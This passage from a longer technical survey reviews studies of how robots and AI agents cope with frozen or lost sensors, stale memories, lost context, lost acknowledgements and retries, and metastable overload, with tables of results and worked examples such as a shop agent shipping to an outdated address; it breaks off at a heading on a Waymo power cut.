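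In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of black and frozen camera images on two models that control a robot arm from images and written instructions. In one simulated test, the model π0.5 completed 95.3% of tasks with working cameras. It completed 21.3% when the camera on the robot's wrist was black from the start, and none when that camera kept sending its first image. The arm also knocked other objects out of place in 42.7% of runs with the frozen image and 5.3% of runs with the black one.

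Frozen images are hard to detect from the robot's early behaviour. For the first second, the arm moved in almost the same direction as with a working camera, but between 2.5 and 4 seconds its movements had almost no relation to the correct ones. A test with a one-second freeze could therefore miss the problem. However, when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, both models dropped the object more often with black images than with frozen ones.

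A system can correct the error of a held reading by predicting how the value has changed since. In the cart example, the robot would subtract 2 metres for every second without a reading, which would give the right distance if the relative speed stayed constant. If that speed rose by 1 metre per second every second, the prediction would be wrong by 0.125 metres after 0.5 seconds and by 2 metres after 2 seconds. Predictions therefore need a time limit or a check against other evidence.

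Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, built such a check into a method called MINT. When a robot arm loses its fixed cameras, MINT predicts the images from those cameras and from the wrist camera, which still works. It then compares the predicted wrist image with the real one. If the two differ too much, MINT stops using predicted images for the rest of the task, and the model continues with the remaining cameras. The method improved success under camera loss for both models tested.

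*CAP* (2026) gives an example of a prediction that persists after conditions change. A humanoid robot climbed a staircase with its camera covered and then stepped onto flat ground, while its internal prediction could still indicate stairs. The robot took two more steps as if it were climbing. A version trained with the prediction sometimes left out took only one such step.

Switching to other sensors works only if they carry the missing information, and even then a model may fail to use it. Suh and colleagues removed the objects from the wrist camera's view but left them visible to the scene camera. Success fell to between 0 and 2.7% because the models could not rely on the scene camera instead. Training can reduce this dependence on one camera. Blacking out one camera in 20% of training examples raised success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7% to 53.0%, although the training had included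 no frozen images.

A corrupted image may still contain enough information to be repaired. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested a filter on 300 cases in which noise and blocked patches appeared partway through a robot's task. The filter improved success under noise and changed the results of undisturbed runs only slightly.

Stopping to wait for a lost sensor to recover works only if the loss ends with time. In *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, Zhang and Jiao (2026) tested a simulated drone that lost its cameras either for eight seconds or for as long as it stayed in a dark zone. A drone that hovered and waited completed 93 of 96 flights with the timed outage. It completed none of the 96 flights with the dark zone, because the images could return only if it moved.

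### Measuring performance after the signal returns

Most of these sensor experiments never restore the lost signal, so they show how well a system copes without a sensor but not whether it recovers afterwards. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests simulated cars that combine a camera with a laser scanner, and it corrupts one or both sensors in every frame of the route.

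*Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen, 2026) measured how often and how quickly a simulated vehicle recovered after losing the line it was following on the floor. The vehicle turns on the spot to search for the line, and if that fails, it drives back to positions it saved earlier. It found the line again in 86.6% of 119 induced losses, with a median recovery time of 3.26 seconds. If that median covers only the successful cases, the median over all 119 would be longer.

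| Experiment | When the loss ends | What it measures after the return |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, robot arm | Never | Nothing |
| Jiang and colleagues, robot arm | Never | Nothing |
| *CAP*, humanoid robot | Never | Nothing |
| *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, cars | Never | Nothing |
| Berntzen and colleagues, ground vehicle | When the vehicle finds the line | Whether and how fast it resumes tracking |
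| Zhang and Jiao, drone | After eight seconds, or outside the dark zone | Position error and completion of the flight |

Zhang and Jiao give the most detailed account of the return. To complete a flight, the drone had to pass a set of points beyond the place where the loss began. In the last second of the 32-second flight, it also had to be within 30 centimetres of its route, with its cameras tracking again and its position estimate off by less than 15 centimetres.

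The recovery method detects a loss after 0.15 seconds without a camera update. The drone then brakes and flies back up to half a metre along its own path. If the images return on the way, the darkness must depend on the place, so the drone flies through the dark zone without backing up again. If they do not return, it waits up to six more seconds before continuing. It backs up only once per outage so that it does not repeat a move that did not help.

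| Strategy, with the same flight controller | Timed outage, flights completed out of 96 | Dark zone, flights completed out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep flying | 70 | 69 |
| Hover and wait | 93 | 0 |
| Brake, back up, then wait or cross | 92 | 70 |
| The same, with a map made before the loss | 93 | 85 |

Without the map, backing up gave almost no advantage over flying straight through the dark zone. The main difficulty came when the images returned. During a loss, the drone estimated its position from motion sensors alone, and the error grew to about 8 centimetres after four seconds and 25 to 30 after seven. If the drone had waited or backed up, the returning images showed surroundings its cameras had already captured, and only 2 to 8% of the error remained. On the far side of the dark zone, the images showed new surroundings, and the position estimate sometimes stayed badly wrong. This happened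 in 20 of the 88 flights that the researchers could classify. The drone completed 18 of those 20 with the map and 9 when it repeated them without it.

Correcting the drone's position with the map sometimes increased the error. Of 620 corrections across several sets of flights, 98 reduced the error by more than 5 centimetres and 26 increased it by more than 5. In all 26 cases, the error was below about 3.3 centimetres before the correction. The recovery method also put the drone 9 to 13 seconds behind schedule on a 32-second flight. All flights were simulated, on a single circular route with no obstacles, and the cameras always failed completely.

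A similar test for a robot arm could freeze its camera feed for one, two or four seconds, then restore the feed and let the arm continue. Comparing those runs with runs where the feed never freezes and runs where it stays frozen would separate the damage done during the freeze from the arm's ability to recover afterward.

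## Stale memory and lost context

A memory is stale if it was true when the agent stored it but is no longer true, for example when a customer moves house and the agent keeps the old address. A frozen camera causes the same problem when it shows a robot a scene that has since changed, but an agent's memory can cause it over months. Context is lost when the agent no longer has something it needs, such as the reason for an earlier decision.

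### Where an agent keeps information

An agent keeps information in its model's weights (the numbers learned in training), in its context, and often in an external memory store, such as a database of notes. The agent searches this store and copies the results into its context.

| Place | How information goes stale | How information gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The world changes after training, or the operator goes back to an older model | Further training displaces earlier learning |
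| Context | A fact changes after the agent has read it | The session ends, or a summary replaces the conversation and leaves a fact out |
| External store | The agent misses an update, or the operator restores an old backup | Someone deletes an entry, or the search fails to find it |

Stale memory behaves like a silent fault in a tool result. An agent with an old address has no reason to ask for the current one, although it would have to ask if it had no address at all. Losing one detail can also make another stale. If a customer writes "deliver to my sister's flat until 1 June" and a summary leaves out the date, the agent will have the wrong address from 2 June.

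### Testing for a stale memory

A test of stale memory has five steps:

1. Store a fact through an ordinary conversation. A customer gives the shop's agent her delivery address, 12 Mill Lane.
2. Change the world. She moves to 8 Harbour Street.
3. Supply evidence of the change, or withhold it.
4. Ask the agent what it believes.
5. Give the agent a task that depends on the fact, and check what it does.

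The right behaviour depends on the evidence in step 3.

| Evidence | Example | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | She writes that her address has changed to 8 Harbour Street | Ship to the new address |
| Indirect | She mentions unpacking boxes at 8 Harbour Street | Ship to the new address, or confirm it first |
| Only in a source | The shop's customer records contain the new address | Check the records before shipping |
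| None | She tells nobody | Confirm an old address, if the shop's rules require that |
| No change (control) | She still lives at 12 Mill Lane | Ship there without needless questions |

Suppose the agent stores the note "Delivery address: 12 Mill Lane" in March. In June the customer writes that she has moved, and the agent adds "Customer now lives at 8 Harbour Street" but doesn't delete the old note. When the tester asks where she lives, the agent finds the June note and answers correctly, but when asked for a replacement kettle, it searches for "delivery address", finds the March note and ships the kettle to Mill Lane.

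The tester should ask the question and set the task in separate copies of the same state. Otherwise the agent's answer would put the new address into its context and make the task easier. With 100 such scenarios, the results might look like this:

| | Ships to the new address | Ships to the old address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the new address | 52 | 30 | 82 |
| States the old address | 3 | 15 | 18 |
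| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

This agent would score 82% on a test of beliefs alone, but it sends only 55% of its parcels to the right place. In 30 of the 82 scenarios (37%) where it states the new address, it still ships to the old one. The control shows how many parcels would go to the wrong place even if nobody had moved.

Even after a correct delivery, the March note is still in the store, so the tester should repeat the shipping task after further conversations.

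### Updates that agents find but do not use

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested beliefs and actions separately in 400 scenarios. In each, a user mentions a fact and later mentions something that makes it untrue, without pointing out the change. Some scenarios concern a single fact, as when a user living in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Others require a further inference, as when a user who cycles to work later breaks a leg. Unrelated conversations surround the two messages, bringing the total length to as much as 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

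Each scenario has three queries, for 1,200 in all. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third is a task that depends on the current situation, such as planning this week's commute, with no mention of either message. The table averages the scores for the two kinds of scenario.

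| System | Direct question | False assumption | Task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the memory system LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM, the proposed remedy | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

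Most systems accepted the false assumption almost every time. Real customers make such assumptions too, for instance when they ask the shop to use "the usual address", so a test with only neutral questions would miss this weakness.

Scenarios that needed a further inference were harder, and Gemini's score on direct questions fell from 92% to 69%. Some of these inferences are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who lived in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the system is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday.

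LightMem's failures mostly occurred after retrieval. Its search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but it still answered 56.1% of those wrongly. On the tasks, the search returned the new evidence in 67.8% of cases, but LightMem failed 78.6% of those. Earlier, when the new evidence arrived, LightMem had found the matching old entry among its top three results 60.5% of the time, but had marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

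CUPMEM checks old memories when new information arrives. It works in three stages:

1. A language model extracts possible changes from each new conversation.
2. The system looks for old entries that the change could affect, including entries on related subjects. A move, for example, may affect the commute. It then keeps each entry, marks it as stale, replaces it, or marks the current value as unknown.
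3. When the user asks something, the system treats only active entries as current facts. It rejects assumptions that rest on stale ones.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. On tasks, CUPMEM scored 37.5%, well below the 63.0% Gemini scored without any memory system. Like the shop's agent, CUPMEM often recognised a change without acting on it.

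Every scenario in *STALE* contains a change, so the scores do not show whether a system would also discard facts that are still true. A control in which nothing changes would test this. The language model that graded the answers agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time.

### Old notes that look new

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) examined which features of an old note lead a model to follow it. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 scenarios in which the model had to choose one of three actions, such as booking one of three rooms.

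In half the scenarios, the old note was the only information about the right choice, and the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. The paper calls this over-trust, but following the note was sensible because there was no sign that anything had changed. These results are therefore weak evidence of a fault in the models.

The other half provide a better test because their prompts also contained the correct value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar. Without any note, all four models chose correctly at least 98% of the time. The researchers then added an old note and made it look increasingly credible, for example by dating it later than the calendar entry.

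| Model size (parameters) | Follows a plain old note | Follows the most misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The three largest models ignored an old, plain note, but the largest followed the most misleading note every time. Hu and Ramachandran tested all 16 combinations of four features of the note to separate their effects. A later date increased how often the models followed the note by 52 and 56 percentage points in the two largest models, and by 26 and 15 in the two smallest. Removing the label that identified the text as notes added 23 to 39 points, and an official-sounding source added only 11 to 14.

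A date only one day later was enough to produce most of the effect. In a separate check, the larger models read the dates correctly. They seem to have followed a reasonable rule, trusting the newest information, but the date was wrong. An operator could cause the same problem by restoring a backup with software that gives every restored note the date of the restoration.

Hu and Ramachandran also compared two remedies. One added a source and a date to every item, and the other removed the old note before the model saw it.

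| Model size (parameters) | Old and current items unmarked | With sources and dates | Old note removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49% correct | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Removing the old note worked best, but the researchers already knew which note was old, and a deployed system would have to identify it. The calendar entry was fixed text in the prompt, so the study did not test whether an agent would look up the current value by itself.

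### Old and new facts side by side

An old fact can do more harm than irrelevant text of the same length. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used numbered statements, where a statement with a higher number replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. For each of 74 questions, the model received four statements. In one version, these were the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, they were the current fact, the old fact and two unrelated statements.

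Both models answered all 74 questions correctly without the old fact. With it, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 correctly (44.6%) and Qwen3-14B answered 65 (87.8%). In all 50 errors, the models gave the old value, although the prompt had explained the numbering.

Retrieving more text lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy. On 100 questions about a history of 455 statements, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the search limit rose from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the results always included the current fact. In a longer history of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

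Part of the harm may come from what the models learned in training, because the old facts often matched real-world knowledge while the updates were invented. For example, one old statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the update named Thomas Kyd. A model that answered "Beaumarchais" may have relied on its training as well as the old statement. Using invented people and places for both facts would separate these two causes.

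All three studies found that a model can have the current fact in its context and still use the old one. Tests should therefore record whether the search found the current fact, whether it also found the old one, and which one the agent used.

The studies agree less about model size. In *STALE*, Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.3% and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 14.6%. Qwen3-14B resisted old facts better than Qwen2.5-7B, but it also belongs to a newer generation, so size may not be the reason. In Hu and Ramachandran's study, larger models were better at ignoring an old note, but worse when the note had a false later date. Larger models may use the available clues more consistently, which helps only when those clues are correct.

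### Errors that stay in the context

An agent's own mistakes also stay in its context, where they can lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make every later turn wrong.

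The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They kept the history the same length, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected.

Asking the models to recheck their earlier totals did not reliably help. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy then fell sharply. Keeping only the most recent turns worked better, but a running total requires only the last result. An agent handling a customer's complaint, for example, might lose the order number if it dropped the earliest turns.

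Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers. This may be because of how they learned to reason, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. A simulated user either gave the whole task at once or revealed it piece by piece. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. The performance of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as that of the others.

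The models often guessed the missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. This may explain why the two studies disagree about reasoning. In the running-total task, the model always had the information it needed to recompute the answer. In the conversations, it had to guess, and the reasoning models wrote longer answers, which tended to contain more assumptions.

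Laban and colleagues also tested ways to repair a conversation with two models on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Piece by piece | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Piece by piece, with all earlier pieces repeated each turn | 61.8% | 65.3% |
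| Piece by piece, with everything restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

GPT-4o scored 76.6% when the user restated everything at the end of the old conversation and 90.9% when it received the same list in a new one. The earlier conversation therefore lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points, even after the model had all the information. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was about 18 points. Similarly, in Shnaidman's experiment, removing a misleading exchange worked much better than retracting it.

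The cause is still in dispute. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user wants, and they report a method that reduces the loss. Newer models have since replaced those used in both 2025 studies, so the size of these effects may have changed. The *STALE* results for two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, show that newer models can still have trouble revising conclusions from an earlier conversation.

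### Lost reasoning in Claude Code

Removing earlier text can also do harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a fault that deleted the model's reasoning from users' sessions. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to its reasons for earlier code changes. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to make resuming a session cheaper by clearing old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour.

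Because of a bug, the software instead cleared the old reasoning on every later turn of that session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most of Anthropic's own sessions. The bug also overlapped with a lower default level of reasoning, in place from 4 March to 7 April, that made Claude Code worse. The report does not include measurements of the harm the bug caused.

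A tester could look for such a fault by running the same long task in two sessions and leaving one idle for more than an hour halfway through. The test should continue for many turns after the break, because clearing the reasoning once was intended and the damage came from clearing it repeatedly. In both sessions, the tester should also ask the agent why it made an earlier choice.

### Ways to restore a good state

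Each way of removing bad information can also remove good information or add work.

| Method | What it does | What it loses or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | Show the agent which fact is newer | Mislead the agent if a date is wrong |
| Expiry | Deletes facts after a set time | Deletes old facts that are still true, and keeps recent ones that are not |
| Checking at write time | Compares new information with old memories as it arrives | Takes extra model calls, may discard valid facts, and misses changes the agent never hears about |
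| Re-reading the source | Looks up the current value before acting | Takes time, and fails if the source is unavailable or outdated |
| Clean context | Starts a new conversation with only the necessary facts | Loses reasons, unfinished work and any instruction left out |
| Saved checkpoint | Returns the agent to an earlier copy of its state | Loses everything valid that the agent has learned since |

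Suppose an agent stores 100 facts, ten of them outdated, and an expiry rule deletes 40 facts, including eight of the outdated ones. The share of outdated facts falls from 10% to about 3%, but the agent also loses 32 facts that were still true. A test that covers only outdated facts would miss this loss, so the test set should also include facts that have not changed.

Re-reading the source works best for facts that have one, such as an address in the customer records, whereas a customer's preference may exist only in an old conversation. After reading the source, the agent should replace or remove the old note, since the models in Hu and Ramachandran's study sometimes followed an old note even when the same prompt contained the correct value.

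A clean context removes errors from the conversation but not from the external store. If the shop's agent starts a new session and rereads its false note, the error returns. Someone also has to decide what to carry over into the new session. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to summarize everything the user has told it and starting a new conversation with that summary. But if the summary includes the model's own wrong guesses, the new conversation will start with the same errors.

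A checkpoint must predate the error, and with a stale memory nobody may know when the error began. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't undo what the agent has done in the outside world. Suppose that at 10:20 the shop's staff discover the false note from the 10:00 outage and restore the agent to its 09:55 state. This removes the note, but also the agent's record of the replacement parcel, so the agent may book another one. The agent also loses any address change from those 25 minutes, so the repair itself makes its memory stale. The software should therefore compare the restored state with the courier's bookings and the current customer records before the agent resumes work.

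## Delayed and lost messages

An agent can also act on outdated information because the message with the latest facts arrives late or not at all. Messages can go wrong in five ways.

| Fault | Controller acting on sensor readings | Agents waiting for one another |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Reacts to an earlier situation and may overcorrect | Everyone who needs the message waits, or gives up at a time limit |
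| Varying delay | Can't tell how old a reading is unless it has a time stamp | A fixed time limit is long enough for some messages and too short for others |
| Loss | Has to hold the last reading, predict or stop | The receiver waits until its time limit, or forever if it has none |
| Duplication | No harm if the reading gives a position, but an error if it gives a movement to add | An agent may do the same job twice |
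| Reordering | An older reading replaces a newer one | A cancellation may arrive before the order it cancels |

A delay can keep a controller from settling even when every reading is accurate. For example, suppose a robot is 10 centimetres to the right of its line and corrects by the full distance in its latest reading. With fresh readings, it reaches the line in one step. If each reading is one step old, the robot reaches the line and then moves 10 centimetres past it, because the next reading still shows the old error. Its position relative to the line goes 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and keeps repeating this cycle. A robot that corrects by only half the distance overshoots by at most 2.5 centimetres under the same delay, and its swings die out.

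A fault in the network may reach an agent in a different form, or not at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted the network used by groups of language-model agents in 3,600 runs and recorded no effect on the messages the agents received in 36.0% of them. A fixed delay became a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%. Retries produced duplicate messages, but duplicated network packets did not. Testers who want to study the agent should therefore inject the fault into the message itself.

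### The lost acknowledgement

Losing a confirmation can do more damage than losing a request. Suppose the shop's agent has to pay a supplier 400 dollars:

1. The agent asks the payment service to send 400 dollars.
2. The service makes the payment.
3. The confirmation disappears on its way back.
4. The agent receives a timeout error.
5. The agent repeats the request, and the service pays another 400 dollars.

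The agent would have received the same error if its first request had never arrived, in which case the retry would have been right. There are three common ways to deal with this uncertainty.

An idempotency key is a label that identifies one intended action, such as a payment. The agent's software attaches the key to the request and reuses it for any retry. The service stores each key with its result, so when it receives a known key, it returns the stored result instead of paying again. In *UndoBench*, Sah and colleagues calculate the key from the task, the tool and the arguments of the call, so the agent's software can recreate it after a crash. However, two intended payments with identical details in one task would get the same key, and the service would make only one of them. If the agent rewords the payment reference when it retries, the key changes and the service pays the supplier twice.

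The agent can also check the state before it retries, for example by asking the service for a list of recent payments. This works only if the service offers such a query, and a payment still in progress may not be on the list yet.

A compensating action offsets a duplicate after it has happened. For example, the shop could ask the supplier to refund the second $400 payment. The compensation can also fail partway, a fault that Sah and colleagues list but did not test.

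### What UndoBench found

Sah and colleagues' main study used 12 workflows, including a subscription renewal, a wire transfer and a software release. They ran two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, in two agent frameworks with three recovery methods and 20 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 paired trials. In every disrupted run, the service carried out an action but the agent never received the confirmation. A run with a duplicate action counted as a failure.

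The agents succeeded in 83.54% of the clean runs. They repeated 46.72% of those successes under the fault, a share called the conditional recovery rate.

| Method | Response to an error | Conditional recovery rate | Trials with duplicate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | Repeats the call up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Idempotency keys | Repeats the call with the same key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
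| Local journal | Consults its own record of calls, but cannot query the service | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The journal could not detect whether an action had gone through, so it mostly retried. Because it also had no compensating actions available, the study provides little evidence about how well compensation works.

The keys helped only where the server recognised them. The next table counts recoveries among tasks that succeeded in the clean run, so it leaves out the one workflow that never succeeded there.

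| Workflow | Protection against duplicates | Plain retry | With keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription renewal | Server recognises keys | 32 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wire transfer | Server recognises keys | 52 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Automatic notifications | Server recognises keys | 74 of 74 | 74 of 74 |
| Change to a database's structure | Database rejects a repeated change | 25 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| Cloud deployment and software release | A repeat changes nothing or the service rejects it | 160 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
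| Five others | None | 0 of 360 | 0 of 360 |

The servers in the last five workflows ignore keys, so every retry there produced a duplicate. The method with keys gained 86 recoveries, 76 of them in the two payment workflows. The other ten came from the database workflow, where the database rejects repeats under either method, so the keys may not have caused them.

The overall advantage of 10.7 points therefore comes from only three workflows, so it was not statistically significant when Sah and colleagues resampled whole workflows (interval 0 to 24 points).

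In a follow-up experiment, Sah and colleagues tested whether missing server support was the obstacle by giving all 12 workflows servers that recognised keys and running them with two commercial models. These runs produced no duplicates and had a conditional recovery rate of 97.24%, compared with 33.20% for the same models with the original servers. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent called any tool, because the model's provider returned an error.

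### Newer models and the moment of the fault

The two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, also had low recovery rates, so the problem found in the main study is not limited to small models. They succeeded in 80.69% and 77.71% of clean runs, but their conditional recovery rates with plain retry were only 21.08% and 21.89%. Duplicates occurred in 65.62% of Gemini's trials and 51.25% of GLM's. A more capable model probably helps little because the retry software repeats a failed call without checking whether the first one worked.

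With the original servers, keys raised the two models' combined rate from 21.48% to 33.20%. The increase also narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.053). The commercial models ran the same 12 workflows, so their results add evidence about models but not about how often real services would cause the problem.

Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. In four workflows with several steps, the researchers interrupted the commercial models' calls before, during, or after the service made its change. They also added a fourth method, which checks the state before retrying.

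| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Local journal | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

A retry is safe if the failure comes before the change, and all four methods did about equally well in that case. After a failure partway through the change, a retry repeats steps that have already taken effect. Checking before retrying led to recovery only in the cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new service was running and move on to the next step. In the software release, a leftover lock file blocked the retry. In a storage workflow, the check could not detect the partial upload, so the agent uploaded the file again.

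The results for checking should be treated with caution. Sah and colleagues added this method after the main study. In one set of runs with lost confirmations, across 11 workflows, it recovered every task that had succeeded in the clean run. But in seven of the 11, the check was inconclusive and the agent did not retry. That was always the right choice, because only the confirmation had been lost and the action had gone through. If the request had been lost instead, not retrying would have left the supplier unpaid. A fair test should mix lost requests with lost confirmations and give the agent the same error for both.

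All of these services were simulated, and each run contained only one fault.

### Messages between agents

When several agents share a task, a lost message can leave one of them without the information it needs. Zhou and colleagues studied this with 100 tasks, such as running a web shop and repairing software, and three models. They arranged the agents in three ways:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that decides on the answer.
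- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- **Flat:** the same chain as in the sequential arrangement, plus a direct route that carries the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.

Under faults, the flat arrangement completed 53.0% of its runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential arrangement and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. This gap is mostly due to where the faults occurred. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, and the direct route carries a copy of that evidence. When a request to the worker or a tool's reply was lost instead, the arrangements differed by less than one percentage point.

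Recovery depended on whether the agents could get the missing information again. In 110 runs on shop administration without the direct route, a tool's reply went missing while the worker was still calling tools. The agents later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. All 28 runs in which they did not receive another table failed. When the worker's final evidence went missing in the same 110 cases, no agent called a tool again and every run failed.

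When the worker's evidence was late or missing, every failure gave an immediate signal, whereas 76.2% of failures gave none when the evidence arrived incomplete. The scoring was strict, and some runs with correct final answers counted as failures because the required evidence was missing.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection. When messages went missing or arrived twice, resending messages and discarding duplicates raised success from 0% to 100%. When part of the evidence was missing, checking it and fetching it again raised success from 55.6% to 100%. This second protection works only if the system can still reach the original information. In another test of the sequential arrangement, the combined protections rescued all 18 runs when only the first handoff was corrupted, but none when the fault also affected the replacement messages. Testers should therefore keep some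 faults active while the system tries to recover.

### One second of delay in ChatDev

A short delay can also appear to lengthen a run by much more than the delay. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a single one-second delay to ChatDev, a system in which several agents design, write and test a program. They ran 30 tasks five times in each condition and divided the extra running time by the injected delay.

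| System | Delayed event | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent demonstration | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Two-agent demonstration | Message between agents | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

The large gap between mean and median suggests that a few very long runs dominate the ChatDev averages. For example, if nine of ten runs took 7 seconds longer and the other took 530 seconds longer, the mean increase would be about 59 seconds. Which delay looks worse also depends on whether the comparison uses means or medians.

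Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the slowdown as a delay that spreads through later steps. But they report no measure of variation between runs and no comparison between two sets of fault-free runs. ChatDev makes many model calls, and their number and length can change from run to run even without a fault. Because the slowdown is divided by one second, each extra second of ordinary variation adds one to the apparent amplification. The results are therefore weak evidence that the delay caused most of the slowdown.

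### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original problem has ended. Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) introduced the framework, which separates the trigger, such as a surge in demand, from the sustaining effect that keeps the system failing.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend an unanswered request every four steps. If a surge left 350 requests in the queue, the spare capacity of five requests per step would clear them in 70 steps if clients did not retry. But a new request would wait about ten steps, so its client would send it three times. The server would receive about 90 requests per step, and the queue would keep growing even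 though demand had returned to 30. By the same rough calculation, a queue of fewer than 140 requests would clear by itself, because the wait would stay under four steps.

A test under light load would miss this failure. With ten new requests per step, even three copies of each make only 30 requests, and the server recovers. Testing one agent at a time may never create a queue. Testers should therefore run the system at its usual load and keep that load going after the fault ends.

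Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents, and one outage at IBM lasted over three days. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, describes these failures as rare, but they can account for a large share of severe outages. Huang and colleagues attribute to them at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade.

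Operators usually end a metastable failure by rejecting some requests or restarting the system. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that these measures treat the symptom. In their simulation, the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. It also disappears, without the extra waiting, if the server handles original requests before retries. They also describe an incident at a gaming company in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. A monitor that checks only for overload could therefore miss some of these failures. The evidence comes from conventional software, but agents that share a model, a database or a human helpdesk could create the same kind of loop.

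### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

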